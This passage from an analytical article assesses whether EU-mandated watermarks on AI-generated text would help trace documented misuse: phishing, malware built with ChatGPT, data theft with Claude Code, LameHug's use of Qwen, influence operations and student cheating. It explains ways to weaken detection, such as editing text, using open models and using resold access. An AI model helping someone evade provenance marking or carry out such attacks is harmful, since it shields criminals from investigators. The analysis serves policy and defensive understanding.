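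*AI vs. AI*, a September 2025 Microsoft report on a phishing campaign against US organisations, describes a malicious attachment disguised with code that a language model had probably written. Microsoft inferred this from the code's style, including its overly descriptive names and needlessly elaborate structure. Such evidence requires neither a watermark nor a provider's cooperation, but it is less certain, and an attacker can change the names.

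### Malicious code

The mismatch between documented misuse and the European marking rules is clearest for malicious code. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes a Russian-speaking developer who used ChatGPT to improve Windows malware. The developer opened a series of accounts and abandoned each one after a single conversation about a small change to the program.

A detector would have been unlikely to find a watermark here. Each answer was mainly code, which limited the model's choice of tokens, and the finished program mixed several answers with the developer's own work. Most victims of Windows malware receive a compiled program, which contains machine instructions instead of the source-code tokens that carried the watermark. An investigator could test the original code only after finding it on a seized computer or in a public repository.

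Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped to break into networks, choose which data to steal and write ransom notes. Only the notes are well suited to a text watermark, because they are prose addressed to the victim and a criminal may not bother to edit them. The police could now submit a note to Anthropic's detector, because Claude's watermark covers such text.

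With a positive result, they would know which company to ask for account records, which could be valuable if Anthropic had not yet noticed the account. In this case, Anthropic found and reported the misuse without a watermark, so detecting one in the note would have added little.

The commands that an AI agent sends during an attack are harder to trace because they are short, their syntax is fixed, and victims may never see them as text. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported an extreme example, a malicious program called LameHug that sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available Alibaba model, and executed the commands that came back. Even if the service running the model had used a watermark, the marking duty would not have covered the output, since it was code and also communication between machines.

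### Academic cheating

Watermarks are much better suited to student essays, and cheating is common enough for detection to matter. In June 2025 the *Guardian* reported almost 7,000 proven cases of cheating with AI at UK universities in the 2023–24 academic year, or 5.1 per 1,000 students. The true number is probably much higher. In the *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, 18 percent of undergraduates said they had included AI-generated text directly in their work, though some may have had permission.

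A 1,500-word essay has about 2,000 tokens and allows plenty of choice in wording. The expected z-score is therefore about 10 if a watermarked model wrote all of it and the student changed nothing. Universities are also among the organisations that would get detector access under the Code.

Editing hinders detection more than these figures show, because a university needs very strong evidence before it punishes a student. For a false positive rate of one in a million, the z-score has to reach about 4.8. A detector would still find nearly every essay with a tenth of its words replaced by synonyms. With a quarter replaced, the expected z-score would be 3.7, and the detector would find only about 15 percent of essays. It would find 92 percent if the threshold allowed a false positive rate of 1 percent. A university could use that threshold to decide which students to talk to, but it is too lenient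 for deciding whom to punish.

The watermark would also miss many kinds of assignment. The legal duty does not cover programming exercises, mathematical solutions leave little choice of words, and short answers fall below 200 tokens. OpenAI's default applies only in the EU, so students in the UK would normally receive unmarked text from ChatGPT.

The guidelines list student homework as an example of personal use, so the AI Act does not require students to disclose AI help with it. The provider still has to mark the text. The university's rules determine whether the help was allowed, and a watermark cannot show whether a student had a model write an essay or only translate it.

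Puccetti expects schools to make more use of separate AI systems whose logs teachers can read. Teachers would be able to see both what a student asked for and what the model wrote, including for code and mathematics. But students could still use another chatbot at home.

### Models without a watermark

These calculations all assume that the person uses a watermarked model, but recent evidence suggests that many attackers do not need one. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a clear rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

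People who run an open model themselves can leave out the watermark. When access is resold, the provider still runs the model and can watermark its output. A detector could then identify the model, but the account records would lead to the reseller or the owner of a stolen account.

European law covers only some uses of open models. An open-source licence does not exempt a complete AI system from Article 50(2), so a company that builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it in the EU under its own name has to mark the output. But the duty does not apply to a model released on its own. The Commission only encourages the developer to include a mark, and a criminal who runs the model privately has no reason to add one.

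For open models, Puccetti recommends structural marking, which builds the signal into the model's weights. Puccetti rates this approach lower than ordinary watermarking for detection and considers it easier for outsiders to imitate. Gloaguen and colleagues found that further training can also weaken such a signal.

Most of the large Western providers have signed the Code. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories to the provider section contained 95 organisations as of September, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and xAI were not on it. Any system these four companies offer in the EU still has to meet the legal requirements, but people elsewhere can use their downloadable models without a watermark.

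### Deterrence or a label for honest users

Supporters of watermarking can argue that it is useful even if it doesn't stop every determined criminal. It makes misuse harder, because people must find another model or rewrite the text, and it catches those who are careless or produce text in bulk. This is close to Aaronson's original argument that most misuse depends on hiding the model's involvement.

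The influence operations offer some support. The operators used ChatGPT in 2025 even though capable open models were available, which suggests they valued convenience. OpenAI also noted in a May 2024 report that some operations had published its models' refusals by mistake. People who don't read their posts before publishing are unlikely to rewrite each one to remove a watermark. If the watermark remains, the pooling calculation shows that even very short posts could expose them.

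But ChatGPT's text had no watermark at the time, so the operators had no reason to avoid ChatGPT. Switching to a model without a watermark may also be easy, because open models are cheap and a short political comment or scam message does not require the best model. The National Cyber Security Centre's finding shows that attackers already use open models for harder work. Watermarks are more likely to deter students, many of whom use a familiar chatbot for convenience and would face serious consequences if caught.

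Critics can reply that watermarks mainly label text from honest users, who have no reason to remove them. For example, suppose models that watermark their output write 300,000 of a million long articles. Suppose also that 1,000 of the million are harmful, and that half of those come from the watermarking models. A perfect detector would then flag 300,000 articles, of which 500 are harmful. That is 0.17 percent, compared with 0.1 percent of all articles, so detecting a watermark barely helps identify harmful ones.

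This objection is strongest for fraud and malicious code, where the main concern is what a message or program does. It is weaker when using AI is itself the deception, as with an essay that a student must write alone or 50 comments that supposedly come from 50 citizens. In those cases, a watermark is direct evidence of the misconduct if the rules or the author's claims exclude AI help.

Article 50(2) aims to let people distinguish AI-generated content from other content. Most AI-generated content is harmless, so labelling honest users' text is also consistent with the law's aim. A reader may want to know that a model wrote a product review even if nobody has broken a rule. But most readers cannot check because of the restrictions on text detectors.

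Threat reports from 2027 onwards may show whether watermarks change behaviour, since they will cover the first full year after the December deadline. Fewer abusive accounts at OpenAI or Anthropic would not be enough to show deterrence, because the same people might have moved to open models, where no provider can count them. Investigators would also have to find out which models produced the propaganda, scams and malware that continue to appear.
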